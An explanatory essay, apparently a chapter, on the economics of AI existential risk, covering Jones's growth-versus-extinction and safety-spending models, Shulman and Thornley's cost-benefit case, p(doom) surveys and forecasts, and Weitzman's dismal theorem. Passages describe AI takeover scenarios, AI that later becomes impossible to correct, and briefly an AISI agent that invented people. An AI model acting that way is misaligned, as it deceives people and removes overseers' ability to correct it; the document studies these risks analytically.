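In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes another route, in which smaller harms build up and interact until society can no longer recover. She calls this an *accumulative* risk, in contrast to the *decisive* risk of a sudden takeover by superintelligent AI. Her scenario combines manipulation, insecure computer systems, surveillance and loss of trust, economic instability, and violations of rights. Each makes the others harder to repair. A government that people distrust, for instance, will struggle to coordinate the response to a cyberattack. Eventually, a shock that a healthier society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

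A simple model shows how this could happen without any dramatic change. Suppose a society's resilience starts at 100 points, AI-related harms remove 7 points a year, and repairs restore 5. A long power failure across several countries would cause permanent collapse only if resilience had fallen below 60. The society would survive such a failure during the first 20 years, but not after that. If repairs restored 7 points a year instead, resilience would stay at 100 and the society would survive the failure whenever it happened.

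The takeover argument depends on agents that pursue unintended results and overpower their makers. Accumulation requires no such agents, because people could cause most of the harms themselves with obedient AI tools. Its causes are all familiar, but its outcome, like extinction, allows no recovery. It is therefore an ordinary risk if classified by its causes but a distinct one if classified by its outcome. The same event can also be part of both scenarios. AISI's agent, which invented people, is a small sign of what a disobedient system might do, and it also gives software maintainers another reason to distrust strangers.

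The accumulative account also has weaknesses. Almost any lasting social problem could contribute to a collapse, so the account needs evidence about where the threshold lies, and nobody has measured it. Societies also repair themselves, often after a crisis frightens people into acting. Many states have collapsed while people elsewhere carried on, so an existential catastrophe would require recovery to fail nearly everywhere at once. Heavy dependence on the same few AI systems makes such a failure somewhat more plausible than it used to be, but it is still far from established.

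If harms accumulate in this way, an ordinary cost-benefit analysis could miss them. Suppose each of 100 AI products lowers resilience by half a point. An analyst who assesses one product alone would find that society could still survive the power failure, and would probably approve the product. After 100 approvals, resilience would have fallen from 100 to 50, and society could no longer survive the power failure.

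## Putting a price on extinction risk

Most economic models of AI catastrophe leave out harms that accumulate slowly and study a simpler danger, in which AI makes everyone richer unless it kills everyone. Economists can then ask how large a chance of extinction is worth taking for the sake of growth, and how much people should pay to reduce it. Charles Jones has tried to answer both questions.

### Growth against survival

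In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) starts with an AI that society can run for as long as it likes. Each year of use makes everyone 10% richer and carries a 1% chance of ending the world. Jones made up these numbers to illustrate the trade-off.

The best time to stop depends on what a year of life is worth. If a 40-year-old American has 40 years left and a life is worth $10 million, each year is worth about $250,000. That is roughly six times what the average American consumes in a year ($40,000 in Jones's figures). Society should keep the AI running until

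v(c) = g/δ

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption, g is the growth that AI brings, and δ is the yearly risk of extinction. In the example, g/δ is 10 and v(c) is 6, so society should switch the AI on. If the yearly risk were 2%, g/δ would be 5, which is less than v(c), and society should never switch it on.

As people get richer, v rises, because another dollar matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying. How fast it rises depends on the utility function, which converts consumption into wellbeing:

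u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ)

The important number is γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. When γ is 1, the last term becomes log c. Jones gives death a utility of zero and chooses the constant ū so that v equals 6 today.

| Consumption, compared with the US average today | Wellbeing if γ = 1 | Wellbeing if γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 2 times | 6.7 | 6.5 |
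| 4 times | 7.4 | 6.75 |
| 55 times | 10.0 | 6.98 |
| Infinite | no limit | 7.0 |

When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, and v doesn't reach 10 until people are 55 times as rich. Society should therefore run the AI for 40 years and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. Society should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk has reached 4%. When γ is 3, it should stop after about two and a half years, with a total risk of 2%.

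Under the same formula, people who agree on all the facts might still disagree about AI. With γ = 2, v is 2.5 for somebody who consumes half the American average and 13 for somebody who consumes twice the average. The poorer person would want to switch the AI on, and the richer one would refuse. Basing the decision on the average American would settle this disagreement without giving either of them a say.

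### A one-time gamble

In Jones's second model, society takes the whole risk at the moment it adopts AI. If people survive, growth rises permanently from 2% to 10% a year. A planner who maximises expected welfare should adopt AI if the risk is below

δ* = 1 − U₀/U_AI

where U₀ is total discounted welfare without AI, and U_AI is total welfare with AI if everyone survives. With γ = 2 these totals are fairly easy to calculate. Jones discounts the future at an effective 2% a year, half of it to allow for ordinary deaths. Living at the ceiling of 7 forever would be worth 7/0.02 = 350. People actually live somewhat below the ceiling, and growth gradually closes the gap. The gap costs 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 25 at 2% growth, but only 1/(0.02 + 0.10) ≈ 8 at 10% growth. U₀ is therefore 325 and U_AI about 342, which makes the highest acceptable risk 4.9%.

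The table gives the highest acceptable risk for other cases, including an extreme one in which AI makes consumption infinite at once.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1.01** | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| **2** | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| **3** | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

At γ = 2, even infinite consumption justifies an extinction risk of at most 7.1%, because it can't raise anyone's wellbeing above 7. If γ is 1 or less, infinite consumption justifies any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds that conclusion unappealing and notes that much of economics uses values of γ above 1.

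All these figures assume spectacular growth. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth may fall short of this because production depends on its weakest links. Software makes up about 2% of American GDP, so an infinite supply of it would make the country only about 2% richer. With γ = 2 and no other growth, a permanent gain of 2% would justify a risk of at most 0.3%. Jones adds that weak links may delay the benefits of AI while the harms come quickly.

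### Longer lives

The acceptable risk rises sharply if AI also lowers mortality. In the columns for longer lives, AI halves the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. At γ = 2, this raises U_AI from about 342 to 458 and the acceptable risk from 4.9% to 29%. Extra consumption soon stops adding much to wellbeing, but each extra year of life adds as much as the one before. Jones says that mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units". From an individual's point of view, cancer and an AI catastrophe are both ways to die, and a person may accept more risk of one to reduce the risk of the other.

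This is the strongest argument for taking a large gamble on AI, but the 29% applies only if society must choose between taking the gamble now and never having the cures. If ordinary research, or AI tools confined to medicine, would halve mortality anyway, welfare without the risky AI would be 438 instead of 325, and the acceptable risk would fall back to 4.3%. Jones acknowledges that delaying AI could have a similar effect if the delay made AI safer.

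### A rule for safety spending

In his second paper, Jones assumes that somebody will build advanced AI and asks how much people should spend to make it safer. He begins with Covid-19, when Americans faced a mortality risk of about 0.3% and limited their activity so much in response that the country lost nearly 4% of GDP. Many experts put the risk from AI at least that high, so spending on a similar scale might be worthwhile.

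Jones does not want to rely heavily on the comparison. The pandemic was short, and there is little reason to think that 4% was the right amount. His earlier study with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow found that Americans would have been willing to give up 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic. The effect of staying at home on infections is also much easier to see than the effect of a research grant on the risk from AI.

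The model replaces the comparison with a choice. A person with income y spends x on safety and consumes the rest, c. The risk of extinction is δ(x), which falls as x rises. V is the welfare the person can expect from the rest of life, and β discounts it because it lies in the future. The person chooses x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x))·β·V, where c + x = y

At the best choice, the last dollar does equal good in either use. If u′(c) is the wellbeing from one more dollar of consumption and −δ′(x) is the fall in risk from one more dollar of safety, then

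u′(c) = −δ′(x)·β·V

Multiplying both sides by x and dividing by u′(c)·c gives

x/c = [−δ′(x)·x/δ(x)] · δ(x) · [β·V/(u′(c)·c)]

If s is the share of income that goes to safety, x/c is the same as s/(1 − s). Calling the first bracket η and the last one Ṽ gives Jones's rule:

s/(1 − s) = η · δ · Ṽ

The responsiveness η (eta) is the percentage fall in risk from a 1% rise in spending, δ is the risk that remains, and Ṽ is the value of remaining life relative to yearly consumption. The justified spending rises in proportion to each factor, so a risk twice as large justifies roughly twice the spending.

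Jones then uses numbers he considers low. He sets η to 0.01, which means that spending 1% more would lower a 1% risk to 0.9999%. He gets a Ṽ of about 180 by dividing $10 million by annual consumption of $56,000.

0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

By this calculation, Americans should spend about 1.8% of GDP, or more than $550 billion a year, on reducing the risk. Jones called spending at least that much "likely optimal" in the January 2025 draft, but wrote only that it "could be optimal" in the March draft.

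### What the full model recommends

In his full model, Jones assumes that the risk is 1% without any spending to reduce it, that no amount of spending can lower it below 0.5%, and that spending a year's GDP would lower it to 0.75%. He also assumes that the danger comes after ten years and that people pay every year until then, and he gives no weight to future generations.

| Assumption changed | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
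|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations, varying the risk, the effectiveness of spending and the value of life. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the simulations and zero in about a third.

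Spending nothing is best when the risk is small or money does little to reduce it. As a rough test, Jones multiplies the effectiveness of a decade's spending by the most that people would pay to eliminate the part of the risk that spending can remove. If the product is below 1, even the first dollar is not worth spending. In the baseline case, it is 3. It would fall to 0.6 if spending could remove only a tenth of the risk instead of half, or to 0.3 if the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%. The case for spending therefore requires a belief that AI is dangerous and some confidence that safety work reduces the danger.

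These results are the same in the January and March drafts, and Jones presented them again in August 2025. The abstract of the published chapter (Jones 2025, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*) keeps the more modest claim that spending at least 1% of GDP a year "can be justified" in most of the scenarios.

### Whether the numbers add up

The larger figures in the drafts don't fit well with the value of life they start from. At $10 million a life, an American would pay $100,000 to remove a 1% risk entirely. Spread over ten years, that is about 12% of GDP per head each year. Yet in the model's baseline, people pay 15.8% a year for ten years to cut the risk by only a third, from 1% to 0.67%.

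Spending the first year's worth of GDP would cost about $86,000 per person and lower the risk by 0.25 percentage points. That reduction is worth $25,000 per person, so an ordinary cost-benefit analyst would reject the spending.

The mismatch seems to come from the units. The number 180 compares the value of a life with one year's consumption, but in the full model people pay for ten years. The value of a life is only about 18 times what a person consumes in a decade. With that correction, Jones's test for spending nothing gives 0.3 at the baseline instead of 3, and the best spending is zero. Many more of the simulations would also give zero. The simple calculation still gives a positive amount. If people pay for ten years, 1.8% becomes 0.18%, or about $56 billion a year.

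That would still be far more than anyone spends today. DT Next puts actual spending at 0.03% of what Jones said could be justified, which is roughly $90 million if the comparison is with 1% of GDP. Jones told Gilson (2026) that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". In recent talks he has called $100 billion a year, a third of 1% of GDP, easy to justify. That would cost $1 trillion over ten years. With 330 million American lives valued at $10 million each, the spending would be worth the money if it lowered the risk by at least 0.03 percentage points, for instance from 1% to 0.97%.

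Nobody knows whether the first $100 billion would lower the risk enough to justify spending it. Jones's baseline curve implies a reduction of only about 0.001 percentage points, a third of what is needed. But he chose the curve for convenience, and the first $100 billion could easily do far more, since the most promising research would probably come first. It could also do nothing if the research did not help. I think the case for spending tens of billions is fairly good and the case for spending a tenth of GDP is poor, but both judgements depend on how much the spending would lower the risk, which no one has measured.

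### Spending for the sake of people alive today

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, reach a similar conclusion with a simpler calculation. They write for longtermists, people especially concerned with making humanity's long-term future go well. Longtermists often argue that extinction would be terrible because it would prevent an enormous number of future lives. Shulman and Thornley think governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if they ignore that argument.

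They consider a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. It would cost less than $400 billion over a decade, and they assume that it would lower the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, so each American's risk of death would fall by about 0.055 percentage points. Their calculation then runs as follows:

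1. Across 330 million Americans, the package would save 181,500 lives in expectation.
2. At $7 million each, the lowest value in the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
3. Discounted at 7% a year for ten years, the highest rate that American agencies had to use, the benefit is $646 billion.

The benefit exceeds the cost even though each of these choices makes the benefit smaller. About 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans who are already alive, and their share alone is worth $517 billion. With the department's usual value of $11.8 million, a 3% discount rate and a 0.5-percentage-point fall in risk, which Shulman and Thornley consider a better estimate, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

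The calculation is less informative about AI than about the package as a whole. AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the cost, and most of the money goes to pandemic defences. The AI spending alone would be worth its cost if it lowered the risk by about 1 in 65,000. That reduction is small, but the chapter does not separately estimate what the AI measures would achieve.

The assumed fall of 0.1 points is also a judgement. To make it plausible, Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to picture many worlds like ours and consider whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand. They are far more optimistic than Jones. In his baseline, Americans would spend about $124 trillion for each percentage point of risk removed, compared with $4 trillion in theirs. This is why their package passes an ordinary cost-benefit test and his first year's GDP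 does not.

Counting only American lives understates the package's value, because it would protect other countries too. If it cost $1 trillion, it would be too expensive for the United States alone on the cautious figures, but it could be worthwhile for several countries that shared the bill. Jones suggests funding AI safety research with a tax on AI chips.

### The weight of future generations

Leaving out future people makes the case for safety easier to accept, but it also omits what many people would regard as the worst part of extinction. Jones can include them in his model by adding their welfare to V. He tries a very limited version, counting only as many future people as are alive now and valuing each of their lives at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old. This triples the value of survival and raises optimal safety spending in his baseline from 15.8% of GDP to 29.5%. The units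 problem affects the level of both figures, but the increase is clear.

There is no obvious reason to count only one generation. Suppose the eight billion people alive today could have a thousand times as many successors. Counting only the people alive today, at $10 million each, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a billion is worth $80 million. If the successors count equally, the same reduction is worth about $80 billion. With even more successors, almost any sacrifice would be worthwhile for a tiny reduction in extinction risk.

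Shulman and Thornley say that this argument "overshoots". A government that took it seriously might cut pensions and medical care to build underground colonies whose residents trained to restart civilisation, and voters would soon remove it. Shulman and Thornley therefore want longtermists to argue for ordinary cost-benefit analysis in politics, which they think would reduce existential risk by almost as much. Citizens who care about the distant future could still vote to pay for refuges, and the government would count their willingness to pay like any other preference.

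That is sensible political advice, but it leaves the present generation to decide how much future people matter.

Caring more about the future can either lower or raise the extinction risk we should accept. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones lowers the discount rate for the case of infinite consumption. At γ = 2, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, since extinction would destroy a more valuable future. But if AI also halves mortality, the same change in the discount rate raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%.

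This surprising result comes from the way the model counts people. It holds the birth rate fixed, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever, and a planner who hardly discounts the future gives that growth enormous weight. Jones replies with a simpler example in which a fixed number of people are born each year. Doubling their lifespan doubles the number alive at any time, and a planner who adds up everyone's wellbeing would accept a 50% risk of extinction to achieve it. But if people with longer lives had half as many children, the population and its total wellbeing would stay the same, and the planner would accept no risk. This planner is indifferent between one person who lives for 200 years and two who live for 100 each. Someone who values longer lives mainly for the people who live them need not accept either answer.

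### When the planner would rather not build it

Jones treats extinction as a danger that people face once. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner allow it to come later, because an AI that starts with good aims might lose them or fail to correct them as circumstances change. They divide the path to catastrophe into four uncertain events: transformative AI arrives (p₁), it takes over the main decisions from people (p₂), its aims conflict with human welfare (p₃), and, if they do not conflict at first, the AI later proves impossible to correct (p₄).

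p(doom) = p₁·p₂·p₃ + p₁·p₂·(1 − p₃)·p₄

If each probability is 50%, the first route to catastrophe has a 12.5% chance and the second 6.25%, for a total p(doom) of about 19%. Similar totals can hide important differences. If AI is certain to arrive but has only a 30% chance of taking over, a 30% chance of bad aims and a 50% chance of being impossible to correct, p(doom) is about 20%. People would then have a 70% chance of keeping control of a very useful technology, compared with only 25% in the first example. These numbers are illustrative, and the next section discusses where such probabilities come from.

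A small, permanent risk of extinction can be worse than a larger, temporary one. Suppose that after a takeover there is a 0.1% chance of extinction each year. Humanity would survive for 1,000 years on average, but extinction would eventually be certain. At a discount rate of 1%, this annual risk removes about 9% of the value of the future, as much as a one-time risk of 9%. At a discount rate of 0.1%, it removes half.

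Growiec and Prettner find that a planner acting for humanity would pay a great deal to reduce the risk of extinction from AI and, if that risk can't be eliminated, might prefer not to develop the technology at all. The exception is when wellbeing has no upper limit, as in Jones's model with γ = 1, because the gains from abundance can then outweigh the risk of extinction. Even then, the planner would pay a very large amount for safety.

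Their conclusions depend heavily on the assumption that growth can explode only if AI takes over. They argue that slow human decisions would otherwise hold the economy back, and that competition would push companies and governments to hand decisions over to AI. In the model, if people keep control, growth speeds up without exploding and there is no extinction risk from AI.

With γ = 2, people would lose little by settling for 5% growth under human control. Jones's formula gives that path total welfare of about 336, compared with 342 for 10% growth after a takeover. A planner should therefore choose the slower path if the takeover carries a risk of extinction above about 1.7%. This supports keeping advanced AI under human control, a narrower restraint than giving it up, but the restraint works only if governments can stop companies from handing over control.

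### From small risks to everyone's death

Economists base the value of a statistical life on small risks, often around 1 in 10,000 a year, so critics can reasonably ask whether it applies to human extinction. The objection has little force against Shulman and Thornley's package, because the package lowers each American's risk of death by only about 1 in 1,800 over a decade, or 1 in 18,000 a year. People make decisions about risks of that size when they buy a smoke alarm or take a dangerous job.

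The objection is stronger for a 1% risk, and stronger still for risks of 20% or 30%, because economists can observe hardly any choices involving risks that large. Jones's first paper deals with this by using a utility function to extend the value from small risks to large ones, but the result for a large gamble depends heavily on γ.

The value of a statistical life also comes from decisions in which everyone else survives. A worker who accepts extra pay for a dangerous job can expect his children to outlive him and his savings to help them. An economist can learn very little from his choice about what he would pay to prevent a disaster that would kill his children too.

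The planner in Jones's model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same. Extinction is therefore a very large ordinary risk in the model. Jones concedes that many people consider the 10% chance of extinction much worse, and that agreeing with them could lead to more caution.

An analyst could account for some of the difference by treating extinction as, say, twice as bad as the deaths of everyone now counted. In the one-time gamble with 10% growth and γ = 2, the acceptable risk would then fall from 4.9% to 2.4%. But economists can't learn whether the right multiple is two or a hundred from what people pay for safety devices such as smoke alarms.

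## When probabilities are unknown and the worst outcomes dominate

Every calculation of this kind requires a probability of extinction, and economists have mostly had to assume one. Jones used 1% in his baseline. Other possible sources are surveys of AI researchers, panels of forecasters and statements by well-known individuals, but their estimates range from well under 1% to more than 50%.

### Where the estimates come from

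Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed researchers who publish in leading AI venues. It collected its latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the group wrote to 19,874 email addresses, received 2,052 replies (about 10%) and analysed 1,580 of them. The main question was how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%. Including answers to two other versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

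The survey's wording covers more than extinction. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, acknowledges in her *FAQ* on its methods that nobody can tell how much of the probability refers to everyone dying. A researcher who answers 10% might mean a 1% chance of extinction and a 9% chance that people survive but permanently lose power. In that case, an economist who put the whole 10% into Jones's model, which puts a value on deaths, would overstate the risk of extinction tenfold.

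Critics also suspect that worried researchers are more likely to reply. Grace answers that the invitations did not mention risk and that about 95% of those who started the 2023 survey finished it. Researchers who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, the same as everyone else. That is good evidence that worried researchers did not produce the result, but it also means that answers varied little with how much people had thought about the question.

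The choice of respondents can still make a large difference. In the 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the mean answer to the main question was 16.2%. Organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked their audience nearly the same question beforehand and got a mean of 50.5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the gap partly to the kind of person who attends such an event.

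The format of the question can matter even more. In a 2023 study by Ezra Karger and colleagues, people who answered in percentages gave a median extinction risk of 5%. Others, who first saw examples of rare events such as death by lightning and then answered in the form "1 in X", gave a median of 1 in 15 million. Grace doubts that an effect this large would replicate, and points out that someone who means 0.0001% but feels obliged to give a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5.

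Forecasting panels give participants more time and ask narrower questions. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade one another. In 2026, it asked a standing panel about a lesser catastrophe, in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives separate answers for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030.

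| Who answered | Event | Median probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, at any time | 10% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Expert panel, 2026, slow progress | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026, rapid progress | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 10% |

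Individual estimates varied widely around the medians. The middle half of the AI experts in 2022 ranged from 0.25% to 12%, and few participants changed their minds during the tournament. In a later project, the institute brought together forecasters who were worried about AI and sceptics, and looked for events by 2030 that might settle their dispute. The typical pair of one worried forecaster and one sceptic differed by 22.7 percentage points. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* estimates that one of the most informative events would close that gap by only about 1.2 points.

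Individuals' estimates differ even more. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, according to Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). In International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026), Geoffrey Hinton calls 10% not unreasonable but adds that "nobody knows how to estimate it". Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares the odds to a coin toss in SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje*. When a Swedish newspaper asked 50 Nordic researchers, three mathematics professors answered 60% to 80%, others thought the risk was low, and a third group refused to estimate it because too little is known (Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*).

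A few philosophers have tried to estimate the probability that AI destroys humanity by breaking it into steps. *AI Survival Stories* (2026) lists four ways in which humanity might survive: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, governments ban the research, powerful systems turn out to have harmless goals, or people detect and disable the dangerous ones. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. Moderate disagreements about each step produce enormous disagreements about the total risk. If each had a 50% chance of failing, given that the ones before it had failed, the risk would be about 6%. At 20% each it would be 0.16%, and at 80% each it would be 41%.

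### The case against using these numbers in policy

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that none of them works for AI existential risk.

1. **Past cases.** Car insurers can rely on the records of similar drivers, who form a *reference class*. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes for AI, but none of these tells us whether people could lose control of a superintelligent machine.
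2. **A tested theory.** Astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact larger than any on record, because they have seen thousands of small ones and understand the physics that connects size to frequency. Nobody has such a theory for AI.
3. **A track record.** A forecaster may ask for trust because earlier forecasts came true. But skill at predicting elections may not carry over to extinction, and rare events give almost no information about skill.

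Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate the point about rare events with two imaginary forecasters. The first always gives the true probability of an event. The second also knows it but never answers below 1%, so events with a one-in-a-million chance get 1%. Under a standard scoring rule, the first forecaster would need something like a hundred million forecasts to be reliably ahead. A good forecasting record therefore can't show whether someone who puts the risk from AI at 1% is right or has exaggerated it ten-thousandfold.

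They also expect the errors to be overestimates. People who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The same scoring rule imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives zero probability to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster is safer giving a higher number.

Narayanan and Kapoor think a guess is not a sufficient reason for a government to restrict AI development. A company may act on a hunch, but a state that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons. The two don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan co-authored Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, which describes the institute's standing panel of 339 experts and its forecasts of outcomes that people will be able to check, such as AI's share of American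 electricity use.

### Why a refusal to estimate still implies a number

Grace agrees that the survey answers are unreliable but replies that governments can't avoid guessing, because any decision to speed up or regulate a technology already relies on a guess about what it will do. Richard Posner showed how to work out the probability implied by such a decision in his book *Catastrophe* (2004). His "inverse cost-benefit analysis" divides what society spends on preventing a disaster by the loss the disaster would cause. The result is the probability at which that spending would be about right.

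The world spends roughly $90 million a year on AI safety. If extinction is valued at a loss of $80 quadrillion, that budget would be about right for a yearly risk of 1 in 900 million, assuming the money removed all of the risk. If the money removed only a thousandth of the risk, the yearly risk would have to be 1 in 900,000 for the same budget to be about right. Officials probably never considered either number, but anyone who defends the present budget on cost-benefit grounds has to defend similar estimates.

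Uncertainty also weakens some of Narayanan and Kapoor's own claims. They say that restricting AI is likely to increase existential risk, and a reader of their essay asked how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor also advise governments to choose policies that help on balance even if the risk is negligible. The same reader suggested that the policies should also work if the risk is high, which is a harder test. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, adds that stating beliefs as probabilities lets others hold people accountable for them.

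The unreliability matters more for some decisions than for others. Shulman and Thornley's AI measures would pay for themselves if they lowered the risk of catastrophe by 1 in 65,000 over a decade. If that risk were 5%, the measures would have to remove 0.03% of it, and if it were only 0.05%, they would have to remove 3%. Somebody could reasonably support the spending at either figure. In Jones's one-time gamble, by contrast, the highest acceptable risk is 4.9% with 10% growth and γ = 2. Half the AI researchers estimate a higher risk than that and nearly all the superforecasters estimate a lower one, so we can't use these estimates to settle whether to take the gamble.

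People with similar estimates do not always want the same policy. In the AI Impacts survey, 34% of researchers preferred faster progress over the next five years and 34% preferred slower progress, according to Portfolio.

### What interest rates reveal

Traders lose money when they are wrong, so some economists have looked for a better estimate in market prices. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish set out the argument in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. In a standard model, the interest rate after inflation is

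r = ρ + δ + γ·g

where ρ is people's impatience, δ is the yearly risk of extinction and g is the expected growth of consumption. People who expect to die soon have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to be much richer, so lenders demand higher interest in both cases. If γ is 2 and investors came to expect 10% growth instead of 2%, the rate would rise by 16 percentage points. An extinction risk of 3% a year would raise it by 3 points. When the three first made the argument in early 2023, long-term real rates in the United States were only about 1.5%. They inferred that investors expected neither explosive growth nor extinction within the next few decades.

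There is fairly strong evidence that investors as a group did not expect an imminent upheaval, but much weaker evidence that they did not expect a moderate risk. A 10% chance of extinction spread over a century is about 0.1% a year, which would raise long-term interest rates by only 0.1 percentage points. These rates often move by more than that within a week for other reasons, and changes in government debt or in pension funds' demand for bonds can easily hide such an effect.

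Traders who disagree with the market also have little incentive to correct it. Someone who expects an AI takeover in 2040 could bet on rising interest rates, but the bet pays only if other investors come to agree before it happens. Someone certain of catastrophe could borrow and spend the money now, but few lenders would offer them enough to move world interest rates. Investors also have no better theory of AI catastrophe than forecasters do, so market prices at best reflect what investors believe.

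A change in interest rates is also hard to interpret. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) that long-term yields typically fell around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. In the standard model, this could mean that investors expected less growth or that they thought extinction was less likely.

### When the tail decides everything

The economist Martin Weitzman argued that not knowing the probabilities can make the expected loss infinite. His "dismal theorem" comes from *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). The reasoning runs as follows:

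1. Write future consumption as a multiple of today's, c = e^Y. If Y follows a bell curve of known width, extremely bad outcomes are so rare that they hardly affect the average.
2. Nobody knows the width, because there are few past cases to learn from. An analyst has to average over all the widths that the data allow, including very large ones.
3. The average has a *fat tail*, in which the probability of a very bad Y shrinks only as a power of its size, such as 1/Y⁴.
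4. With the usual utility function and γ above 1, the loss of wellbeing grows exponentially as Y falls, and has no limit as consumption approaches zero.
5. Exponential growth eventually outpaces any power. The worse the outcome, the more it adds to the expected loss, and the sum never settles.

Weitzman's result is that society would be willing to give up an unlimited amount of consumption today to secure one more unit in the future.

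Suppose a catastrophe halves consumption k times. In Jones's formula with γ = 2, wellbeing, which is 6 today, falls by 2^k − 1. In one world, each further halving is a quarter as likely as the one before. In the other, the probability of k halvings is 1% divided by k⁴.

| Halvings | Loss | Chance if it falls fast | Expected loss | Chance if it falls slowly | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
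| **1** | 1 | 1 in 100 | 0.01 | 1 in 100 | 0.01 |
| **2** | 3 | 1 in 400 | 0.0075 | 1 in 1,600 | 0.002 |
| **10** | 1,023 | 1 in 26 million | 0.00004 | 1 in 1 million | 0.001 |
| **20** | 1 million | 1 in 27 trillion | almost 0 | 1 in 16 million | 0.07 |
| **30** | 1 billion | 1 in 29 quintillion | almost 0 | 1 in 81 million | 13 |
| **All cases** | | | **0.027** | | **no limit** |

The slowly falling probabilities look safer at two halvings of consumption, and no amount of ordinary experience would reveal the danger after many more. But everyone would have starved long before the 30th halving, which would leave people with about a billionth of what they consume today.

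William Nordhaus, whose models Weitzman was criticising, accepted in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the choice of probability distribution matters a great deal. But he replied that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and losses grow without limit as consumption approaches zero. People with such preferences would pay any amount to avoid the tiniest chance of a killer asteroid, and nobody behaves like that. Nordhaus also stressed that societies can learn and change course before the worst happens, depending on how much warning they get.

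Capping the loss makes the expected loss finite. In Jones's formula, death has a wellbeing of zero, so nobody can lose more than 6. The third halving takes consumption below the level at which life is worth living, so every case with three or more halvings counts as a loss of 6. The expected loss is then 0.013 if probabilities fall slowly (the fat tail) and 0.023 if they fall fast, so the fat tail no longer has the larger expected loss.

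Weitzman knew that real losses have some limit, but he worried that the answer would then depend on where the analyst sets it. If the end of humanity counts as a hundred times as bad as the deaths of everyone alive, and every case from the third halving on means extinction, the expected loss with slowly falling probabilities rises from 0.013 to about 0.13. Concern for future generations might justify that multiple, but no market evidence could confirm it. For AI, setting a limit also brings back the earlier difficulty, because the expected loss from extinction becomes the value of survival multiplied by a probability that nobody knows.

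### Several catastrophes at once

Governments could pay to prevent other catastrophes besides those caused by AI. Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck showed in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015) that judging each threat separately can give the wrong answer. Paying to avert one catastrophe leaves people poorer today, so paying to avert another hurts more. It also makes them better off in the future, so they gain less from averting another.

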